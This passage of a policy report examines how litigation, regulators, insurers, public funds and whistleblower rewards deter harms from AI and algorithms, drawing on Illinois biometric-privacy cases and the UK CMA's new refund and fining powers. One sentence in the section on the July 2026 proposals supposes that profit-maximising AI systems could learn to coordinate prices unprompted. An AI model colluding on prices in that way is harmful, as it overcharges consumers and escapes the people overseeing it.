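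Experiments give some support to combining claims. Simard describes one in which people decided over 30 rounds how much to contribute to a common fund. Contributions still declined when those who gave too little had to compensate one person, but held steady when they had to pay for the harm to the whole group. In a separate survey of more than 700 law students, the threat of paying damages had little or no effect on whether they said they would take risks. Both studies are weak evidence about companies, which can hire lawyers to assess the risk.

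None of this research isolates the effect of litigation funding. The studies show what happens when lawsuits become more or less likely, whoever finances them. A direct test would need a sudden change in funding alone. PACCAR came close, but funders rewrote their contracts too quickly for it to be a clean test.

### Face scans in Illinois

The closest test involving AI comes from Illinois, whose Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get people's consent before collecting face scans or fingerprints. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

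The law removes most of the obstacles in the £8 example. Users can often see that an app recognises faces, the damages are large and easy to calculate, and a company can usually comply by asking permission. A company that scans a million faces without consent could owe $1 billion even at the lower rate. A 10 per cent chance of paying that is an expected loss of $100 million, far more than a consent screen costs.

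Facebook paid the best-known settlement. Users sued in 2015 over a feature that recognised people in photographs and suggested their names. The company agreed to pay $650 million, and a judge approved the settlement in 2021. About 1.6 million people claimed, and each was due at least $345. They made up roughly 22 per cent of those eligible, a much higher share than in the UK rail-fares case.

In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, Meta, said it would shut down the face recognition feature and delete more than a billion people's face templates. The timing suggests that the Illinois lawsuit mattered, but Meta cited public concern and unclear rules, and the US Federal Trade Commission had already restricted its use of face recognition in 2019. The settlement also equaled only about three days of Facebook's 2020 revenue. Lawsuits probably influenced the decision, since other states could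 also bring claims, but the Illinois payment alone is unlikely to explain it.

Clearview AI is a harder case. It collected billions of photographs from the web and sells a face-search service, mainly to police. Clearview lacked the cash for a conventional settlement, so it offered class members a 23 per cent stake in the company's value. They would have received more if its business grew, so the settlement was poorly suited to discouraging that business. In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the settlement. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the court wanted a representative of the nationwide class to have agreed to such "meager" benefits. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, reports that the judges also thought the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers'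 chance of a large payout.

A different lawsuit, brought by the nonprofit American Civil Liberties Union under the same Illinois law, did change what Clearview sells. In 2022, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies across the United States. The nonprofit could concentrate on Clearview's conduct because it was not seeking damages for a class. A profit-seeking funder would have earned nothing from that agreement.

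### When damages far exceed the harm

Illinois also shows that the threat can become too strong. In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the state's highest court ruled that every scan without consent was a separate violation. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days could claim $500,000 at the lower rate of $1,000 per violation, even if nobody had misused the fingerprint. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers, or about $1.8 million each.

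The state amended the law in 2024 so that a person cannot recover damages more than once when the same company collects the same data by the same method (DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA’s 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*). In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied this limit to lawsuits already under way, reasoning that the amendment changed only the damages and not what companies had to do (ISBA's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026)).

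In Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, defence lawyers say claimants had used the threat of "annihilative damages" to inflate settlement demands. They note that the Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree with the federal ruling that the amendment is retroactive. Experts expect settlements to shrink, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

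The threat remains large after the amendment. Apple faces a class action worth up to $32.5 billion over face scans in its Photos app, and an appeals court has refused to hear its challenge to certification (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). In October 2026 a judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial (Holland, 2026, *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*). The $32.5 billion figure implies 6.5 million people at $5,000 each. Even at $1,000 each, Apple would owe $6.5 billion for a feature whose harm to most users would be difficult to measure.

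### Did companies protect people or withdraw services?

Some companies kept products out of Illinois instead of asking for consent. Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognises its owners' faces. Google left the state out when it launched a feature that matched selfies with paintings. In 2022 Meta switched off some face filters in Illinois and Texas. It said the filters did not use face recognition, but it wanted to avoid meritless lawsuits. When Meta shut down face recognition more widely, blind users lost automatic descriptions that named the people in photographs.

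These withdrawals show that the threat changed companies' behaviour, but not that the change was an improvement. People who disliked face scanning gained some privacy, while people who would gladly have consented lost a product. The loss of a robot dog is small, but the legal risk could matter more for useful services, such as an online tool that let customers see how glasses would look on them. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports that an appeals court revived a lawsuit over that tool in July 2026 because the court needed more evidence on whether the law's healthcare exemption applied.

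A better response is to design a product so that the company never receives the data. In August 2026 an appeals court upheld Samsung's victory over phone and tablet users because the users had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their biometric data (Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*). The ruling gives other companies a reason to keep face data on the user's device, where a breach of the company's systems could not expose it.

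It is less clear how many companies paid and continued as before. A fair test would compare consent screens, data collection and product launches in Illinois with those in similar states before and after the large settlements. Counting settlements alone would miss companies that complied early and were never sued.

The Illinois experience supports fixed damages for small harms, provided that the amount roughly reflects the harm and the chance of detection. If misuse of a face scan costs someone $20 on average and there is a one in ten chance that the company pays, Landes's rule gives a penalty of $200. On those assumptions, Illinois's $1,000 may be too high, and $500,000 is far too high.

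### How insurers and AI companies are responding

Insurance weakens deterrence if it pays the damages. Simard explains that an insurer spreads one company's losses across its other customers, so that company no longer bears the full cost of its conduct. An insurer can restore some of the incentive to be careful by charging careless companies more or by refusing to cover certain claims.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers appear to worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

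Insurance exclusions have opposite effects on large and small companies. A large company that has to pay its own damages has more reason to test its products. A start-up without insurance becomes even less attractive to funders, so it faces a weaker threat of a funded lawsuit.

Companies are also telling investors more about AI risks. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2023. Reputation was the most common concern. Far more companies were using AI by 2025, and the securities studies suggest that companies disclose risks partly so that shareholders cannot sue them for hiding them. The increase is therefore not evidence that customers' lawsuits are making AI safer.

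There is little direct evidence from AI companies' own decisions. In response to the *Workday* ruling, defence lawyers advised companies to run bias tests under lawyers' direction, which shows that the threat of a lawsuit can affect how companies test their systems. A company that follows this advice may find and fix more bias. But if the results stay secret, the company can also expect to pay less for any bias that occurred before the fix.

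## Would regulators or other arrangements do better?

The CMA can now do better than a funded lawsuit when a small overcharge is visible to anyone on a website. In April 2026 it ordered two driving schools to refund more than 80,000 learners about £9 each, five months after it opened the case. It has achieved much less so far on losses hidden inside an algorithm, which funded lawsuits also rarely find. Public litigation funds and whistleblower rewards could help with some of the harms that both the CMA and funded lawsuits miss.

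### Money, powers and will

A regulator may leave a harm unaddressed because it cannot afford the case, is not legally allowed to act, or has other priorities. Private funding is an obvious remedy only for a shortage of money.

The CMA has less money than funders, but it did not spend its full budget last year. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), it spent £136.1 million in the year to March 2026 and returned £12.3 million to the Treasury. Its staff fell from about 1,130 to about 1,001, mainly through a voluntary exit scheme. The CMA attributes the underspend to efficiency savings and postponed projects, so it does not prove that the budget was generous. But a slightly larger budget probably would not have produced many more cases that year.

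The CMA spent only part of its budget on relevant work, with £14.1 million going to its consumer protection and markets teams and £12.1 million to competition enforcement. A single UK collective action can cost more than either amount. This comparison makes funders' spending look slightly larger relative to the CMA's than it is, because the CMA's lawyers, economists and data scientists also work on these cases but have separate budgets.

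The CMA also has no financial stake in winning. It collected £199 million in fines, fees and levies for the Treasury, more than it spent, but it cannot use the money from a successful case to pay for the next one. The Treasury does, however, let it cover qualifying litigation costs from competition fines, so a defeat in court need not reduce its budget.

The CMA's priorities may matter more than its budget. The government has asked it to favour interventions that help growth and investment, and its consumer work concentrates on "the most harmful and clear cut breaches of the law". That focus is reasonable for a small team, but untested theories about pricing algorithms fall outside it.

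Until recently, the CMA also had weaker consumer powers and could not order refunds without going to court. It used those powers after complaints about ticket sales for the Oasis reunion tour. *Oasis tickets*, by Downes for Which?, reports that Ticketmaster agreed in September 2025 to make its prices clearer, but fans got no refunds.

In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data regulator, published audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let employers filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some inferred people's gender or ethnicity from their names. No rejected applicant could have found this out alone. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, but it cannot order compensation, and the applicants cannot bring an opt-out action under UK law.

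Regulators can be as slow as claimants when a company resists. The ICO fined Clearview AI £7.5 million in May 2022, and more than three years later the two were still in court over whether UK data protection law applied to the company.

American state attorneys general can use strong powers to win large settlements, but they may leave those powers unused for years. Texas has had a law on face scans and other biometric data since 2009, which only its attorney general can enforce, and the first lawsuit came in 2022. Meta settled that case for $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice what it paid in the Illinois class action over Facebook. Google paid nearly as much in 2025 to settle biometric and other privacy claims. The Texas money went to the state, whereas Illinois users received at least $345 each.

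Attorneys general also take cases that would be too small for most funders. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. A funder wanting ten times its outlay could have spent only $250,000 (about £190,000) on that case.

### The CMA's first refund orders

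Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law, fine it and order it to compensate customers. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of global turnover, or £300,000 if that is higher.

The AA, which owns the AA and BSM driving schools, was the first company to receive a refund order. Its websites left a compulsory £3 booking fee out of the price learners first saw, a practice called drip pricing. The AA admitted the breach and agreed to repay more than £760,000. Learners did not have to claim, and according to the CMA, the AA would refund the card they had paid with or send a cheque.

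The sums per person are almost the same as in the £8 example, but the total is less than 4 per cent of a typical £20 million litigation budget, so no funder could have made money from the case. It could not have been an opt-out action anyway, because the AA broke consumer law, not competition law.

Other orders followed, involving the ticket seller StubHub (Lewis Silkin, *Another costly penalty as CMA continues its drip pricing crackdown*, 2026) and the appliance retailer Marks Electrical (Slaughter and May, *CMA settles with Marks Electrical over investigation into pre-selected extra charges*).

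| Company | Refunds | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| AA and BSM driving schools | Over £760,000 | £4.2 million |
| StubHub | Over £590,000 | £889,200 |
| Marks Electrical | £600,000 | £720,000 |
| Gold's Gym, Wayfair and Buy It Direct, combined | Over £440,000 | Over £6 million |

By October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations and settled seven, counting the two driving schools separately. The settlements led to refunds of over £2.3 million and fines of over £11.8 million. These totals come from *Direct consumer enforcement*, a post by the CMA's head of consumer protection (Cochrane, 2026). In November the CMA provisionally found that viagogo, another ticket seller, had also hidden fees (CMA, 2026).

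The refunds so far are small. The government has estimated that hidden fees led UK consumers to spend an extra £595 million to £3.5 billion online in 2023, and the refunds come to less than half of one per cent of the lower figure. Kent's case against Apple may be worth more than 500 times as much as all the refunds combined.

Because of the fines, the orders deter more than their size suggests. The AA paid almost £5 million, about 6.5 times the £760,000 or so in fees at issue. If those fees were all the AA gained, a company expecting the same treatment would expect to lose money by hiding fees if its chance of being caught were above about 15 per cent. In a UK collective action, damages cannot exceed the loss, so even a 50 per cent chance of paying might not deter the company.

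However, the chance of being caught is probably below 15 per cent. Slaughter and May's *CMA settles second drip pricing investigation with its direct enforcement toolkit* reports that the CMA reviewed over 400 businesses before opening its first eight cases, five of them about hidden fees. In 2023, 46 per cent of online businesses used such fees. If the 400 were typical, about 180 of them used hidden fees, and fewer than 3 per cent of those 180 faced a case about it. The true figure may be higher, because some businesses had probably stopped when the law tightened in 2025. The CMA also sends warning letters, which are much cheaper than investigations, and says 90 per cent of the businesses it wrote to about fake reviews changed their behaviour.

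Refunds are only a small part of what the CMA thinks it achieves. It estimates that its consumer enforcement was worth an average of £295.6 million a year to consumers over the three years to March 2026. None of that came from the new refund orders, because the CMA didn't make the first one until April. The CMA has an interest in a high estimate, but nobody has published even a rough equivalent for funded lawsuits.

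The CMA has also started searching for harm, as funders could but seldom do. Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026) describes AI agents that go through companies' websites as a customer would and record what they find. The law firm says this work led to the StubHub, Marks Electrical and Euro Car Parks cases. Euro Car Parks has already paid £473,000 for ignoring a demand for information that some of its officers took for a scam.

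An AI agent can easily spot a fee that appears only at the checkout. The £8 overcharge would be much harder to spot, because every price on the screen might be complete and accurate.

### Do these powers cover harm from AI?

Consumer law applies to a company's AI systems as it does to its staff. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* states that businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. If a chatbot misled a million customers about a fee, the CMA could therefore order refunds without showing that the company was dominant. It would still have to work out which customers the chatbot misled.

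In July 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into how Microsoft told subscribers about changes to Microsoft 365, including the addition of its AI assistant, Copilot. The case does not concern anything Copilot did, but it involves a mass-market subscription, and the loss per person is likely to be small.

A case closer to the RealPage lawsuits began in February 2026, when the CMA opened a competition law investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through STR, a data tool owned by CoStar. The CMA has not found that anyone broke the law, and the current stage may last until January 2027, according to Knights' *CMA investigation into hotel data sharing* (2026). Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* reports that the CMA is also screening for collusion between algorithms.

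If the CMA finds a breach in the hotel case, it can fine the companies but cannot order them to repay their guests. Guests would have to bring a follow-on claim.

### The July 2026 proposals

Proposals in the government's July 2026 consultation would close this gap. According to BCLP, the CMA could order a company that had broken competition law to set up a compensation scheme, or accept the company's binding promise to set one up. People who accepted the money might have to give up their right to sue.

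The government also suggests a presumed level of overcharge, to avoid long arguments between economists. If the presumption were 10 per cent of the price, a customer who paid £68 for the subscription would get £6.80, less than the £8 they lost. The same rule would overpay them if the real overcharge had been £5. For sums this small, a rough payment within a year is probably better than an exact one after a decade, though the errors would add up to a large amount for the company.

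BCLP doubts that these schemes would replace many collective actions. Most current cases are stand-alone claims of abuse of dominance, with no CMA finding for a scheme to build on. The government expects the schemes to suit simple cases, in which it is fairly clear who lost money. The proposals also include no presumption about losses that businesses pass on to their customers. App buyers in a case like Kent's would need such a presumption, because Apple charged the commission to developers.

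The schemes could be most useful where the CMA has proved a breach but no funder will take the case. In the musical instrument claims, for example, the class representative had the CMA's findings and still could not get funding.

A company that reports a cartel before any investigation has begun can already escape a fine. The government is also consulting on whether to make that company immune from damages claims, unless the other cartel members cannot pay. Jones Day's *UK Government Proposes Targeted Reforms to the Competition Redress and Enforcement Landscape* (2026) says this could make early disclosure a decisive advantage.

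Victims would not necessarily lose out from the immunity. If four companies each overcharged their customers by £80 million and one confessed, customers could in principle still recover the full £320 million from the other three, because each cartel member is liable for the whole loss. In practice, though, BCLP points out that claimants usually prefer to sue the company they bought from. The immunity is worthwhile if it exposes cartels that would otherwise have stayed secret, but not if the company would have confessed anyway to avoid the fine.

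It would probably do less for algorithmic collusion than for ordinary cartels. RealPage advertised its software openly, and some landlords may not have thought they had anything to confess. Osborne Clarke also raises the possibility that advanced AI systems told to maximise profit will learn to coordinate prices without anyone intending it. In that case, executives would have no agreement to report.

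| Harm | CMA's consumer powers | Proposed competition powers |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading renewal price | Yes | No |
| Rivals colluding through pricing software | Only if they also mislead customers | Yes, once the CMA finds a breach |
| Unfairly high but clearly stated price | Probably not | Only if the company is dominant |
| False statement by a company's chatbot | Yes | No |
| Misuse of personal data | Only if the company misled consumers | Only if it is also a competition breach |
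| Biased hiring tool | Probably not | No |

### Rules made in advance

A lawsuit for damages can only begin after somebody has suffered a loss. Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules work better than lawsuits when victims are unlikely to sue, or when the company could not pay for all the harm it might do. Both conditions are common with AI. The £8 customers do not know they have a claim, and a start-up whose hiring tool rejects a million people unfairly may have nothing to pay them with. A rule that makes the start-up test its tool before selling it does not depend on victims noticing the harm or on the company being able to pay for it.

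Shavell also explained that lawsuits are better when a company knows much more than a regulator about the risks of its product and the cheapest way to reduce them, as is often the case. The threat of damages lets the company choose its own precautions, whereas a rule may require the wrong ones. Wrong rules are a serious problem for AI, because a rule may be out of date before it takes effect.

Rules written around measurable risks also miss some harms. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) argues that the EU's AI Act suits problems such as algorithmic bias but does little about the loss of trust that follows when AI systems shape what people read. Damages claims would not help much either, because nobody can put a figure on each reader's loss.

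The usual objection to relying on rules is that somebody has to enforce them. New York City provides the best test. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, and employers can largely decide for themselves whether it covers theirs. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

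This rule is poorly enforced, even though anyone can check compliance by visiting a website. Rules about what happens inside a pricing system would be harder to enforce, and the agency would need engineers as well as inspectors.

Rules can still help lawsuits when the regulator does little. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which would preserve the kind of evidence claimants now often lack. A breach of a safety rule can also help claimants under the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

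### Public funds and charities

Some arrangements keep private lawsuits but change who profits from them. Ontario's Class Proceedings Fund has done this since 1992, starting with C$500,000 from a legal charity. It pays for experts and other expenses but not lawyers, who work for a share of the winnings. It also pays the defendant's costs if the claim fails. If the claim succeeds, the fund gets its money back plus 10 per cent of the award or settlement, which it spends on later cases.

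One defeat can be expensive. The fund backed residents of Port Colborne who said that nickel from a refinery had reduced the value of their homes. They won C$36 million at trial but lost it on appeal, and a court ordered the fund to pay nearly C$1.8 million towards the company's legal costs.

An English version would face much larger risks. Suppose such a fund spent £5 million on experts for version B of the £8 claim, had an even chance of winning, and would owe £14 million if it lost, which is what BT was awarded. On average the case would cost the fund £12 million. A £96 million settlement would bring the fund £14.6 million, or £7.3 million on average, so it would lose money. It would break even only if success produced about £190 million.

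Version A would be worse, because 10 per cent of £40 million is only £4 million. A self-supporting fund would therefore turn down the same small cases as a commercial funder, unless the Competition Appeal Tribunal limited what the fund had to pay when it lost. A publicly subsidised fund could take those cases, but taxpayers would then be paying for private lawsuits, and the CMA might be able to do more with the same money.

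A contingent legal aid fund works in much the same way but can pay for lawyers too. Hong Kong has run one since 1984. The fund started with a loan of HK$1 million and takes a share of what successful clients recover. Because Hong Kong has no class actions, the fund supports individual claims, so it is better evidence that a fund can cover its costs than that it can handle diffuse harm. Such funds also risk getting the weaker cases if people with strong ones can find cheaper help elsewhere.

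The Civil Justice Council has proposed an access-to-justice fund for England and Wales. How much it could do would depend on how it was financed. If a funder paid in 5 per cent of a £40 million profit on version B, the fund would get £2 million, a tenth of the cost of another such case. The money might be better spent on investigations, which cost much less and which commercial funders have little reason to pay for.

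Non-profit claimants can seek remedies that bring in no money, as the American Civil Liberties Union did when it got Clearview to stop selling its database to most private companies. But a charity that seeks damages for millions of people faces the same costs as any other claimant, and it may need commercial funders to cover them, as even the charity Which? does.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Rewards for whistleblowers address detection directly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels, but has no similar scheme for breaches of consumer law.

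A £250,000 reward may not be enough to persuade an engineer who knows how a pricing algorithm works to speak up. Doing so could end the engineer's career, as it did for many of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' study of corporate fraud, and senior engineers at large AI companies can earn more than £250,000 in a year. If the £8 company paid a £100 million fine, an American-style reward would be between £10 million and £30 million.

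Large rewards will attract some weak tips, which take staff time to check, and might lead an employee to wait for the harm to grow before reporting it. Neither drawback seems a strong reason to offer no rewards in consumer cases. A scheme would cost little if it paid only out of fines collected, and one good tip could save the CMA from testing thousands of prices.

Rewards would also work well alongside leniency, because a company is more likely to confess if it fears that one of its own employees will report it first.

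### How the arrangements fit together

| | Noticing harm | Compelling evidence | Imposing payment | Compensating people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded lawsuits | Weak, as they usually follow somebody else's discovery | Good, but slow and dependent on court orders | Strong when the total loss is very large | Poor so far, though the Apple case may change this |
| Regulators | Good for visible breaches, largely untested on hidden ones | Strong, and available early | Strong, as fines can exceed the loss | Good in simple consumer cases, otherwise limited |
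| Public funds | Weak, unless they pay for investigations | The same as funded lawsuits | The same, but with less money to keep going | Potentially better, if they take less than a funder |

Regulators help claimants most by reaching a formal decision. For example, guests could use a finding against the hotel chains in a follow-on claim.

Regulators and claimants can also hinder each other. In 2025 seven housebuilders agreed to pay £100 million towards affordable housing, which ended a CMA investigation into whether they had shared sensitive information. The deal was quick and the money will help build homes. But the CMA did not find that they had broken the law, so a buyer who thinks they overpaid has to prove the breach from the beginning, and none of the £100 million is for buyers.

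Compensation schemes could raise the cost of funding stand-alone claims. Follow-on claims are usually the safest collective actions for funders. If the CMA handled the simplest of them itself, customers would get their money sooner and no funder would take a share. But funders would be left with the riskier stand-alone claims and would probably ask for higher returns.

Claimants can use a regulator's published findings, but the usual limits on using disclosed documents mean they cannot simply give the CMA what they learn about an algorithm. If their case settles early, the CMA may never see the evidence. Before approving a settlement, the Tribunal could allow claimants to share such documents with the CMA in confidence.
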